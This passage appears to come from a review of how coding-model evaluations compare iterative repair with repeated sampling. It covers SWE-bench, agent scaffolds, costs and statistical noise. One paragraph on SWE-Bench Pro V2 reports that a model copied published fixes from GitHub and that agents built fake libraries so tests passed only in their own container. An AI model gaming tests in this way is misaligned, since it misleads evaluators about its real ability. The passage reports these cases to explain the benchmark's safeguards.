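For Gemma and Kimi, the shorter history was enough to put repair ahead of sampling. The two Qwen models did worse with the shorter history, and they also gained the most from repair in the standard comparison. Seeing many failed programs may help some models but keep others too close to their earlier attempts. The differences could also be due to chance, because the scores for four attempts match those in the standard comparison and probably come from the same runs. An unlucky standard run would make repair look worse than sampling and also make a long history look worse than a short one.

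A statement such as "GPT-5.4 does better with fresh attempts than with repair" is therefore incomplete without a description of the repair loop, because the result depends on both the model and the loop.

### Training a model to repair

Comparing the same model before and after training is a more direct test of what causes the preference. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained two Llama 3.1 models to repair solutions to programming-contest problems. The model wrote up to three programs per problem and saw the results of the public tests after each failure. It received a reward if its final program passed all the tests, including hidden ones, and reinforcement learning changed its weights to make rewarded behavior more likely.

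In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) did something similar for graphics-processor kernels, starting from the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B. They scored each kernel on correctness and speed, then added the discounted scores of later kernels in the same run to its reward. An early failure could therefore earn credit if it led to a fast solution. They also trained a second copy of the model on single attempts only.

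Each study allowed the same number of programs for every strategy it compared. Gehring and colleagues allowed three programs per problem. Baronio and colleagues allowed 128 kernels per task, either as 128 fresh attempts or as 16 separate repair chains of eight.

| Model and training | Fresh attempts | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 11.8% solved | 10.5% solved |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to repair | 9.7% | 16.0% |
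| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained to repair | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| QwQ-32B, before training | 0.42× average speed | 0.53× average speed |
| QwQ-32B, trained on single attempts | 0.70× | 0.85× |
| QwQ-32B, trained to repair | 0.65× | 1.10× |

Training switched the better method for the 8B Llama model from fresh attempts to repair, and it widened repair's lead for the larger Llama from about 1 point to 10. In two cases, the method also determines which version of a model ranks higher. The untrained 8B Llama beats the trained one with fresh attempts but loses to it with repair. The QwQ model trained on single attempts produces slightly faster kernels than the repair-trained one when both start fresh, but much slower kernels when both can repair.

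The gaps under fresh attempts are small, so the reversals are less certain than the gains from repair. On a second set of contest problems, which Gehring and colleagues used to choose the final version of the model, the trained 8B Llama did better under both strategies. The 70B model's results are more consistent, because repair led by about 12 points on that set as well. In *Kevin*, the reversal applies only to speed. With fresh attempts, the repair-trained model produced correct kernels for 76% of tasks, against 73% for the other model, and both models reached 82% with repair.

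Before training, the Llama models often returned the same program even when the feedback pointed out an error. After training, they made larger changes and fixed more errors. To test whether the models were using the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with test results from an unrelated problem. Repairs succeeded less often, but the chance that at least one of ten runs solved the problem fell only slightly, which suggests that the models had also learned to try more varied programs after a failure.

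Reinforcement learning on single attempts can make repetition worse. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained this way gave the same wrong answer five times in a row on about 70% of the mathematics problems it failed. Training it over several turns, with only "try again" after a wrong answer, improved its success over five turns by up to 14%.

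Liu and colleagues also proved that the best strategy that sees earlier attempts does at least as well as the best one that does not, because it can always ignore them. Showing a model its failures therefore does not have to cause anchoring, although a particular model may not have learned to avoid it. They also explain how a model can be repetitive in both repair and repeated sampling, since training that concentrates its probability on a few answers makes even independent samples more likely to coincide. If Qwen3.6-27B has this problem, it could copy itself often during repair but gain even less from repeated sampling.

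Researchers continued to train models for repair in 2026. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) rewards a model after every turn as it writes and revises kernels. In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models both to fix failed contest programs and to recheck programs that had passed the public tests. Their loop shows the model only its previous attempt and, after a set number of failures, discards that attempt and restarts from the original problem. With this loop, the trained models beat single attempts by 32-billion-parameter models. But the smaller models used several calls per problem, so the result does not show which models would do better with the same budget.

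## Why coding-agent evaluations use the iterative loop

Whether a model does better with repair or with fresh attempts depends on the model, the task and the design of the repair loop. Yet most evaluations of coding agents run a single loop on each task without comparing it with alternatives. In *CUDABeaver*, Li and colleagues call the coding agent's loop iterative by construction. People usually run SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, with iterative scaffolds, but its scoring does not require them.

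### From a single call to a loop

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) contains 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects. The model receives a report or request along with the project's code, and must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The evaluator applies the patch and runs the project's tests, and the task counts as solved if they all pass. The score does not depend on how the model produced the patch. Jimenez and colleagues also wrote that they did not intend their simple methods to constrain later work.

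Those methods had no loop. A search program picked files whose words matched the report, and the model wrote a patch in one call. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In almost half of the tasks, a search that could return up to 27,000 tokens of code found none of the files that needed editing. Many patches were also malformed, and only 27% of those from GPT-4 Turbo, which Jimenez and colleagues tested later, could be applied to the code.

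*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave the model commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and let it run programs. At each step, the model wrote a short thought and a command, then received the output, a pattern called ReAct. The model typically began by reproducing the bug or finding the relevant code, and from about the fifth step it mostly edited the code and ran it again. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of the tasks this way, compared with 1.3% in a single call.

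On a smaller set of 300 tasks, Yang and colleagues also tried the loop with an ordinary command line instead of their special commands:

| Method, with GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| File search and one call | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| Loop with an ordinary command line | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| Loop with SWE-agent's commands | 18.0% | $1.67 |

The methods had unequal budgets, since one SWE-agent run cost about as much as 13 single calls. If each call had a 2.7% chance of solving any given task, at least one of 13 calls would succeed on 30% of the tasks, more than SWE-agent solved. That is an upper limit. The real figure would probably be much lower, because every call would see the same files and fail whenever the search had picked the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues did not measure it, so their evidence for the loop does not include a comparison with repeated sampling at the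 same cost.

The SWE-agent paper used pass@1 as its main measure and limited spending to $4 per task. It also reports six runs of SWE-agent on a set of 300 tasks. The overall score changed little from run to run, but many tasks were solved in some runs and not in others, so several attempts per task would have solved more tasks than a single attempt.

### What the leaderboards compare

Anyone can submit results to SWE-bench's public leaderboards. The most active one uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked in 2024. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 212 entries submitted to this leaderboard and an older one by September 2025. Half came from companies, and the best score on Verified was 76.8%.

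These entries did not all use a simple loop. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025), an earlier study of 178 entries, found designs ranging from a single model with no agent to teams of agents, and no design was consistently the best. The SWE-bench team says the entries on Verified include "multi-rollout and review type systems", which make several attempts and choose one to submit. Submitters do not have to disclose their methods, so a high score may come from one attempt or from many.

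The SWE-bench team therefore runs a separate comparison in which every model uses the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line and a plain ReAct loop. This comparison is now the default view of the Verified leaderboard. It prevents developers from gaining an advantage with a better scaffold, but it measures every model under only one strategy. Until version 2 of the scaffold, the team set the temperature to 0 for every model that allowed it, so repeated sampling would have produced little variety.

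Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an outside evaluation on 484 of the 500 tasks, also gives the model access to the repository instead of a fixed selection of files.

Scores from several attempts appear elsewhere. LLM Stats' *SWE-bench Verified (Multiple Attempts)* lists one model, Kimi K2 Instruct, at 71.6%. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the model made and whether the hidden tests or a selector was used to choose between them.

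### What the agents' source code shows

The plain loop is common among the 13 open-source agents in Rombaut's April 2026 survey. In nine of them, the model decides what to do next, and six of those nine continue one attempt until it is finished. The table groups all 13 by how they use additional attempts.

| Strategy | Agents |
|---|---|
| Continue one attempt | OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode |
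| Make several full attempts and choose one | SWE-agent, with its RetryAgent |
| Branch into alternatives during the attempt | DARS-Agent, Moatless Tools |
| Write many patches independently and vote | Agentless |
| Start again with a different model | AutoCodeRover |
| Vote on a set of candidate patches | Prometheus |
| Repair automatically, but only within an edit the user requested | Aider |

Agentless comes closest to repeated sampling. It narrows down the bug's location over several calls, from files to functions to lines. It then samples 20 patches by default, all from the same prompt, and submits the most common one. According to Rombaut, its developers showed that this approach could match or beat agents on SWE-bench, which would mean the benchmark does not require a repair loop.

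RetryAgent combines iterative repair with repeated sampling. Each attempt runs a complete loop from scratch and may use a different model, and a reviewer model then selects one of the finished patches. Moatless Tools makes switching strategies even easier, since a setting determines whether the same agent works in a plain loop or searches a tree of alternatives.

The survey covers only agents with readable source code, so it excludes Claude Code and other closed products. It also counts agent designs, not the number of people using them. Still, it shows that developers can add sampling to an agent while keeping the loop inside each attempt, so a reason to use the loop is not necessarily a reason to allow only one attempt.

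### Finding the code and fixing small errors

The most obvious reason for a loop is that the model has to find the relevant code. An average SWE-bench project has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, while the developers' fix changes about 33 lines in one or two files. Jimenez and colleagues found that models do badly when the files are chosen by a simple word search.

This is a good reason to allow many calls per attempt, but not to limit the agent to one attempt or to require the model to repair its own failed patches. Agentless searches once and then samples patches, so it avoids much of the repeated reading that made short independent runs inefficient in the Security Institute's study. But every sample starts from the same location, so if that location is wrong, all of them are likely to fail. Separate full attempts use more of the budget but can search in different places.

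A loop also catches small mechanical errors. In 51.7% of SWE-agent's runs on the full benchmark, the model made at least one edit that failed a syntax check. The scaffold rejected the edit, showed the model the error and prompted it to try again. In a single-call system, such an error can ruin an otherwise correct patch. The feedback is exact and the repair is short, so starting over would be wasteful.

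Even these repairs can fail repeatedly. Yang and colleagues found that the model eventually produced a valid edit in 90.5% of cases, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Selection explains some of the drop, but an agent that keeps failing to make a simple edit may be worth restarting.

### Hidden tests

SWE-bench does not show the agent the tests used to score it. Martinez and Franch point out that this resembles ordinary software work, where a bug report rarely comes with a test that exposes the bug. Without those tests, repeated sampling needs a selector to choose among the attempts, and selectors usually lose much of the gain from extra attempts, as the earlier comparisons showed.

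A single loop ends with only one patch, but the agent still has to judge whether that patch is good enough to submit. It usually judges this with tests it chose itself, and in Lin and colleagues' study, most of the commercial agents' wrong fixes passed those tests. A loop can therefore stop at a wrong patch for the same reason that a selector chooses one.

Hidden tests are a good reason to score one submitted patch per task, but not to limit how many patches a system writes before it submits. Agentless and RetryAgent both choose among candidate patches without seeing the hidden tests, and wrong choices count against their scores.

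### How developers use agents

Four of the six agents that continue a single attempt are interactive tools: Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline and OpenCode. The user watches the agent work, corrects it and expects one result. Cline, for example, runs commands in a terminal panel the user can see. Testing one loop is reasonable if the aim is to predict how well such a tool will work for its user.

Making several attempts is also inconvenient on a personal computer. Gemini CLI and OpenCode run commands directly on the user's machine, so two simultaneous attempts could overwrite each other's files unless each had its own copy of the project. Restarting takes work even in an isolated container. For example, whenever DARS-Agent goes back to try an alternative, it resets the container and repeats every command that led to that point.

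These obstacles matter much less in a benchmark. The evaluator can start each attempt in a new container. No user is there to steer the agent, so the benchmark already lacks much of what makes a single loop attractive to users. Users can also abandon a bad session and start another, which a one-attempt score does not measure.

### The cost of long histories

Prompt caching, which discounts text that repeats the start of an earlier prompt, makes repair loops cheaper. In the earlier example, a five-call repair loop sent 3,000 input tokens and five fresh calls sent 1,000. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the loop's input costs the same as 1,200 tokens at full price.

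But fresh attempts also repeat text, because they all start with the same prompt. If they run one after another and get the same discount, their input costs as much as 280 new tokens. Caching then reduces the difference between the loop's input cost and theirs from 2,000 tokens to 920, but the loop's input goes from three times as expensive as theirs to more than four times. The same proportions apply to longer prompts, although fresh attempts on a repository share only the text that comes before the agent's first action.

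Agents often shorten a long history by removing old command outputs, but this changes the earlier text and cancels the discount on everything after the change. Rombaut found a setting in SWE-agent that makes these cuts less often to preserve the discount.

*SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a Princeton leaderboard for a smaller set of tasks, calculates costs without the caching discount, which makes long loops look more expensive than they are. Caching weakens the objection that loops are expensive, but it gives no reason to prefer one long loop to several shorter ones.

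### Training for the loop

Developers increasingly train models to work in loops. The SWE-bench team released SWE-smith in 2025 to help others train models for software-engineering agents. Developers also adapt scaffolds to this training. For example, when Codex CLI shortens a long history, it puts the original context back where the model was trained to receive it.

A model trained this way may do poorly without the loop, so it makes sense to test it with one. But this argument is circular if the aim is to find out which strategy is better. Benchmarks use loops, so developers train models for loops, and that training makes loops work better. Gehring and colleagues found this effect strong enough to change a small Llama model's better strategy from fresh attempts to repair. A ranking based on one loop may partly measure how much each developer trained for that loop.

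This is still not an argument for a single attempt, since several independent runs can each use the loop that the model knows.

### The protocol of SWE-Bench Pro V2

The newest major version of these benchmarks, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same basic arrangement. It revises the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the source of the repository tasks in the Security Institute's study. It removes 89 of the 731 tasks and repairs 391 of the remaining 642, mainly because tests required behavior missing from the instructions and the grading software had faults. On the new version, published in October, 11 systems score between 87.2% and 99.4%, with Claude Opus 5 in first place. On a harder set of 51 tasks, their scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

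An evaluation proceeds as follows:

1. The agent receives the instructions and a container with the repository, from which the researchers have removed any history that reveals the fix.
2. It works for up to 50 minutes, with network access only to the model. There is no limit on steps or cost in mini-SWE-agent.
3. The evaluator saves the changes as a patch, even if the agent has run out of time.
4. The evaluator applies the patch to a fresh copy of the container and runs the hidden tests there.

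Most Claude and GPT models use their developers' own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, while the other models use mini-SWE-agent.

Several of these rules exist because an agent in a loop can do more than write code, unlike a model that can only return a patch. During the revision, one leading model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. It solved only 237 of those tasks once the researchers blocked GitHub. In other runs, agents that could not download a software library built a fake one outside the patch, so the tests passed in the agent's container but failed in the clean one.

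The 50-minute limit does not require a single loop. A scaffold could run ten attempts in parallel within the limit and submit one patch, at roughly ten times the cost, so a time limit does not give two strategies equal budgets. This rarely matters in practice, because mini-SWE-agent and Codex both continue a single attempt, at least in the versions that Rombaut examined.

Cost is probably the strongest practical reason to run each task only once. Dan and colleagues spent an average of $2.90 per task on model calls for the systems using Claude Code, or about $1,900 for all 642 tasks. Five attempts at each task would cost about $9,300 per system. Running each task once is a reasonable way to save money, but it doesn't show which strategy works better, and an evaluator could still run several attempts on a subset of the tasks.

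A separate experiment by Dan and colleagues suggests how much a second attempt can add. They ran GLM-5.3 once on each task with mini-SWE-agent and once with another scaffold, Pi. The model solved 614 tasks with mini-SWE-agent and 620 with Pi, including 21 of the 28 it had failed with mini-SWE-agent. Someone who could use the hidden tests to choose between the two runs for each task would have a correct patch for 635 tasks, or 98.9%, compared with 95.6% from mini-SWE-agent alone.

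The scaffolds may explain some of those 21 successes, but their overall scores are so close that much of the gain probably came from trying again. Dan and colleagues already allowed some retries. If a run timed out or crashed without passing the tests, they repeated it once and counted the second result, but they did not repeat runs that finished on time with a wrong patch.

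## What a fair comparison of coding models requires

An evaluator who tests several strategies still has to turn the results into a ranking, and the right way to do that depends on the ranking's purpose. A company whose product uses a particular repair loop needs to know which model does best in that loop. A government body assessing the risks of AI needs to know how much each model can do when someone uses it well. A customer with a fixed budget wants as many solved tasks as possible, whether the model, the scaffold or the strategy is responsible.

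### One set of scores, three rankings

The same data can produce a different ranking under each scoring rule. *CUDABeaver* reports two scores for each of seven models, one for iterative repair and one for repeated sampling. The table ranks the models by their repair score alone, by the better of their two scores, and by the average of the two.

| Model | Sampling | Repair | Better of the two | Average |
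|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.7% | 29.1% (1st) | 34.7% (1st) | 31.9% (1st) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.1% | 23.0% (2nd) | 23.0% (2nd) | 18.1% (4th) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.1% | 21.6% (3rd) | 22.1% (3rd) | 21.9% (2nd) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13.6% | 19.2% (4th) | 19.2% (5th) | 16.4% (5th) |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 21.1% | 18.8% (5th) | 21.1% (4th) | 20.0% (3rd) |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.2% | 12.7% (6th) | 12.7% (6th) | 12.5% (6th) |
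| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.9% | 10.3% (7th) | 10.3% (7th) | 9.6% (7th) |

The top model and the bottom two keep their ranks, while the four in the middle change rank. Kimi-k2.6 is fifth, fourth or third, depending on the rule.

The repair score is the right one for the company with the fixed loop. The better of the two scores is the closest measure of what a model can do when used well. The average is harder to justify, because nobody chooses a strategy at random. It also depends on which strategies the evaluator included. An average over three kinds of repair loop and one kind of sampling would mostly measure repair.

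Taking the better of a model's two scores tends to overstate its ability, because the higher of two noisy scores is often the luckier one. Suppose a model is equally good at both strategies and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of two points. The higher score will be 1.1 points too high on average. If one strategy is truly five points better, the bias is less than 0.1 points, because luck rarely changes which score is higher.

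The rule therefore favors models that do about equally well with both strategies. Gemma's two scores are half a point apart, so its better score is probably inflated, while Qwen3.6-Plus's probably is not. The two models are only 0.9 points apart under this rule. The bias also grows with the number of strategies tried. With ten equally good strategies instead of two, the best score would be about three points too high.

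An evaluator can remove this bias by choosing each model's strategy on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. The evaluator should also try the same number of settings for every model, or the ranking will partly reflect how much tuning each one received. Li and colleagues found that six of their seven models did better with settings other than the standard ones.

### Ranking systems instead of models

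In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan and colleagues rank systems, each consisting of a model, its scaffold and a reasoning effort setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. This is an accurate description of what they tested. But most Claude and GPT models ran only in their developers' own scaffolds, so the ranking can't show whether a system did better because of its model or its scaffold. It also gives little guidance to someone who uses a different scaffold.

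One study ran three models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks to measure the scaffold's effect. Pi and OpenCode don't have mini-SWE-agent's 30-second limit on each command, and they add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

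GLM-5.3 beats Kimi K3 only in Pi, by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The choice of scaffold does change Inkling's score, since it solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and only 18 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode. The 7.5-point difference is more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 11 systems on the main leaderboard, though Inkling ranks third in every scaffold.

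Dan and colleagues also divided the variation in results among its sources. Differences between tasks accounted for 31.7%, between models for 2.65% and between scaffolds for 0.29%. Another 0.36% came from the interaction between model and scaffold, meaning that a scaffold helped some models more than others. Only the interaction can change the order of models, and here it was about a seventh as large as the effect of the model. But all three scaffolds continue a single attempt in a loop, so the experiment does not show what would happen with repeated sampling.

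Scaffolds matter more on some other benchmarks. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests how well agents program the rules of video games, Qwen-3.8-Max solved between 26% and 44% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), changing the scaffold moved scores by 2 to 8 points, nearly as much as the 4 to 10 points from changing the model. But the margins of error were wide, and the 8-point difference could have been anywhere from 0 to 18.

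A scaffold can also suit a model that was trained in it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two scaffolds: R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE-preview had been trained, and nano-agent, which had not been used to train any of the models.

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
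| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 23.9% |

Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in one scaffold and by half a point in the other. Training probably doesn't fully explain this difference, because the scaffolds also had different budgets, with up to 500 tool calls allowed in nano-agent and 100 in R2E-Gym. Letting each model use its best scaffold would avoid favoring any one model, but only if the evaluator tries the same scaffolds for every model and chooses among them using tasks that aren't part of the comparison.

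### Choosing for a budget

McFadyen and colleagues recommend replacing the single score with a curve that shows the share of tasks solved at each token budget. Readers can then look up their own budget and see where the order changes if two models' curves cross. Producing a curve takes little more work than producing one score at the largest budget, because the evaluator only needs to record when each run first succeeded.

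Plotting score against token budget is more informative on some benchmarks than on others. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million tokens, about the most that published evaluations allow, to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points. Another recommendation is to compare models over the same wide range of budgets, because newer models often show their full advantage only at large budgets.

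Each curve describes only one strategy, so a fair comparison needs one curve for repair and another for sampling. Token prices also differ between models, so a customer has to convert the curve's token counts into money.

In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) separate a customer's evaluation budget, which pays for trying out agents, from the deployment cap, the most the customer will pay to run the chosen one. Using published results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they compared 34 runs on 48 repository tasks. The best run cost $170.78. Another run cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks, a gap of 14.6 points, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

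Across seven benchmarks, the agents that beat every cheaper one were listed in order of cost. Moving to the next more expensive agent on the list brought no significant gain in 27 of 35 cases. The cheaper agents may still have been worse, because on the repository tasks the data could rule out a gap of more than ten points for only 4.8% of pairs of runs.

The published costs were sometimes wrong too. The leaderboard listed the cost of one run as $489.29, while Srinivasan and Menzies calculated $41.76. It had apparently counted cached text twice. Other entries used old prices, which made runs with OpenAI's o3 look five times as expensive as they would be now. Publishing separate counts of new input, cached input and output tokens would let readers recalculate costs when prices change. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) combines the three counts into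 one figure using weights from one provider's price plan, with an output token counted as four new input tokens and a cached input token as a tenth of a new one.

An evaluator can find a suitable agent cheaply by successive halving, which means spending a little on every candidate, dropping the weaker half, and repeating with those that remain. On the repository tasks, this cost about $354, compared with $5,400 for running every agent on every task. In 80% of cases, it picked an affordable agent that was not significantly worse than the best affordable one.

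This target is lenient when results on the tasks do not distinguish many of the agents. Even with a quarter of the full $5,400, the method found the exact best agent only 60.5% of the time. The calculation also assumed that the evaluator knew each task's cost in advance. Srinivasan and Menzies did not try this, but the candidates could include the same model with repair and with sampling, so that a customer could choose the model and the method together.

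### What to hold equal and what to report

Which budget to hold equal also depends on the purpose.

| Purpose of the comparison | What to hold equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether a model learns from its failed programs | Calls, with one complete program per call | Tokens, since repair prompts are longer |
| Measuring what a model can do with a given amount of computation | Tokens | Price per token |
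| Choosing what to buy | Money, including discounts for cached text | Waiting time |
| Choosing a tool for someone who is waiting for the answer | Time | Money, since parallel attempts cost more |

The comparison should also use realistic feedback. McFadyen and colleagues argue that telling a model whether its answer is correct makes most sense where a real user could check, such as by running code or verifying a formal proof. The same applies to choosing among several attempts. If the user has no complete tests, the evaluator should have a selector choose one attempt and score only that one.

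Li and colleagues propose an "evaluation card" that would disclose the settings behind each score. They do not specify the card's fields, but they write the score as pass@k(M, C, A), where M is the model, C the set of tasks and A the settings. A covers the required speed, the strategy, the type of feedback and the amount of history. It does not include the temperature or the stopping rule, both of which may have affected their own comparison of repair and sampling.

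A more complete card would also have to cover:

- the temperature for each strategy
- the stopping rule and the number of calls each model actually used
- whether tests, a model or a person chose the final answer
- the scaffold's version, the reasoning effort and the limits on time and memory
- the number of runs and the rule for repeating runs that crashed

Changing only the temperature can reverse a ranking. In R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% and Qwen3-32B 23.9%, averaged over ten runs, when each model ran at its recommended temperature. With both at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B led by 22.3% to 19.2%, also averaged over ten runs. That gap is about four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Giving every model the same temperature is therefore not always fair. In a comparison of repair and repeated sampling, it matters more that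 each model uses the same temperature for both strategies.

A model can use far fewer calls or far less time than its limit allows. In *CUDABeaver*, the seven models made 3,970 of a possible 7,455 calls. Some runs were short because the model succeeded early, but for the six models with detailed records, rules that detect a lack of progress ended 85% to 99% of the failed runs. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, agents used on average less than 15% of the two hours allowed.

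Disclosing the settings does not supply missing results. A reader who learns that sampling ran at a temperature of 1.0 and repair at 0.7 still cannot work out how sampling would have done at 0.7.

### How many runs a small gap needs

Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, running each ten times. The best and worst runs of each combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points.

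Setting the temperature to 0 did not stop runs from diverging, because small numerical differences in how the computer runs the model can change a word, and then everything after it. For example, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the second solved the task.

They give a formula for the number of runs that each system needs:

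n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true gap between the systems. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. When σ is 1.5 points, detecting a gap of five points takes 2 runs per system, a gap of two points takes 9, and a gap of one point takes 36. A benchmark with half as many tasks would be noisier and need about twice as many runs.

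Many published gaps are smaller than this noise. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the averages of six agent-model pairings differed by less than the typical standard deviation between runs of a single pairing. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of changes to web applications, handles this well by repeating the runs of the commercial models three times and stating that differences of about 0.01 on its 0-to-1 scale do not establish a ranking.

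More runs on the same tasks do not show whether the result would hold on other tasks. To check this, Srinivasan and Menzies use McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that exactly one of two agents solved. If one agent solved all m of these tasks, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)^m, which is below 5% only when m is at least six. With 48 tasks, a gap smaller than 6/48, or 12.5 points, therefore cannot be significant. Since each agent usually solves some tasks that the other fails, Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that a reliable comparison needs a true gap of 20.7 points.

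By the same calculation, a gap between two models on the 213 tasks of *CUDABeaver* must be at least 2.8 points to be significant. In its ranking by repair score, adjacent models from second to fifth place are less than 2.8 points apart.

The computer that runs the agent's programs can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, varying only the limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory added 1.54 points.

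These limits could favor some models over others. On one statistical task, some models start by installing large software packages and run out of memory when the limit is tight, while others write the calculation from scratch and need much less. Repeating the runs on the same machine would not remove this advantage. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the setups are documented and matched, and suggests spreading runs over several days. Evaluators comparing strategies should also give each attempt the same resources, because fresh attempts running in parallel can otherwise compete for memory.

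Repeated runs also show how many tasks a model can solve at least once and how many it solves every time, which a single run cannot. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview at its recommended temperature and Devstral-2 at temperature 0 solved nearly equal shares of tasks per run, 34.4% and 35.4% respectively. But DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks in at least one of five runs, compared with about 60% for Devstral-2. For users who need every run to work, Bjarnason and colleagues also report the share of tasks solved in all five runs, which was 15.5% for DeepSWE-preview.

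### A minimal test for a reversal

To establish a reversal, an experiment has to show that model A beats model B with repair, that B beats A with sampling, and that nothing but the strategy changed. A small experiment could do this as follows:

1. Choose the two models and the tasks before seeing any results from the experiment. Do not select tasks because agents in a loop failed them, since that would favor sampling.
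2. Give each model the same temperature, the same checker and five calls per task under both strategies.
3. End a run early only if it succeeds. A repair loop that repeats itself has to use its remaining calls, and its feedback has to cover every reason for rejection, including a correct program that is too slow.
4. Repeat the whole experiment several times, alternating between strategies on the same machines.
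5. Compare the models task by task, using each model's average success over the runs.

The comparison starts with an interaction test, which checks whether the two models respond differently to the change of strategy. For each task, calculate

d = (A's repair score − B's repair score) − (A's sampling score − B's sampling score)

The test statistic is then the average of d divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of the number of tasks. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

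To show that the ranking reverses, an experiment has to find significant leads for model A with repair and for model B with sampling. A significant interaction between model and strategy is not enough, because A might lead under both strategies by different amounts. The smaller of the two leads therefore determines how many runs the experiment needs.

Four pairs of models switched order in *CUDABeaver*. The table gives the estimated number of runs per model and strategy needed to confirm each reversal on the same tasks, assuming the measured leads are accurate and the standard deviation between runs is two points. Measuring the interaction between model and strategy takes twice as many runs as measuring a single gap of the same size, because it involves four noisy scores instead of two.

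| Model A and model B | A's lead with repair | B's lead with sampling | Runs to show the interaction | Runs to show the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi-k2.6 | 4.2 points | 8.0 points | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemma-4-31B | 1.4 | 9.0 | 2 | about 32 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 7 | about 250 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Kimi-k2.6 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 3 | about 390 |

Showing that these models respond differently to the two strategies would take fairly few calls. Showing that they change places in the ranking would take many more, except for Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi-k2.6. Four runs of that pair would take at most 17,040 calls, not many more than the 14,910 that the original comparison allowed for all seven models. They would also show whether Qwen3.6-Plus does badly at sampling only because of the higher temperature. An evaluator who tested every pair instead of choosing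 one beforehand would have to correct for the number of tests, as Srinivasan and Menzies did.

A study would need more tasks as well as more runs to show that the reversal holds for similar tasks outside the benchmark. Suppose the difference between the two models' success rates varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. Detecting a 4.2-point lead with 80% probability would then take about 400 tasks, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has.
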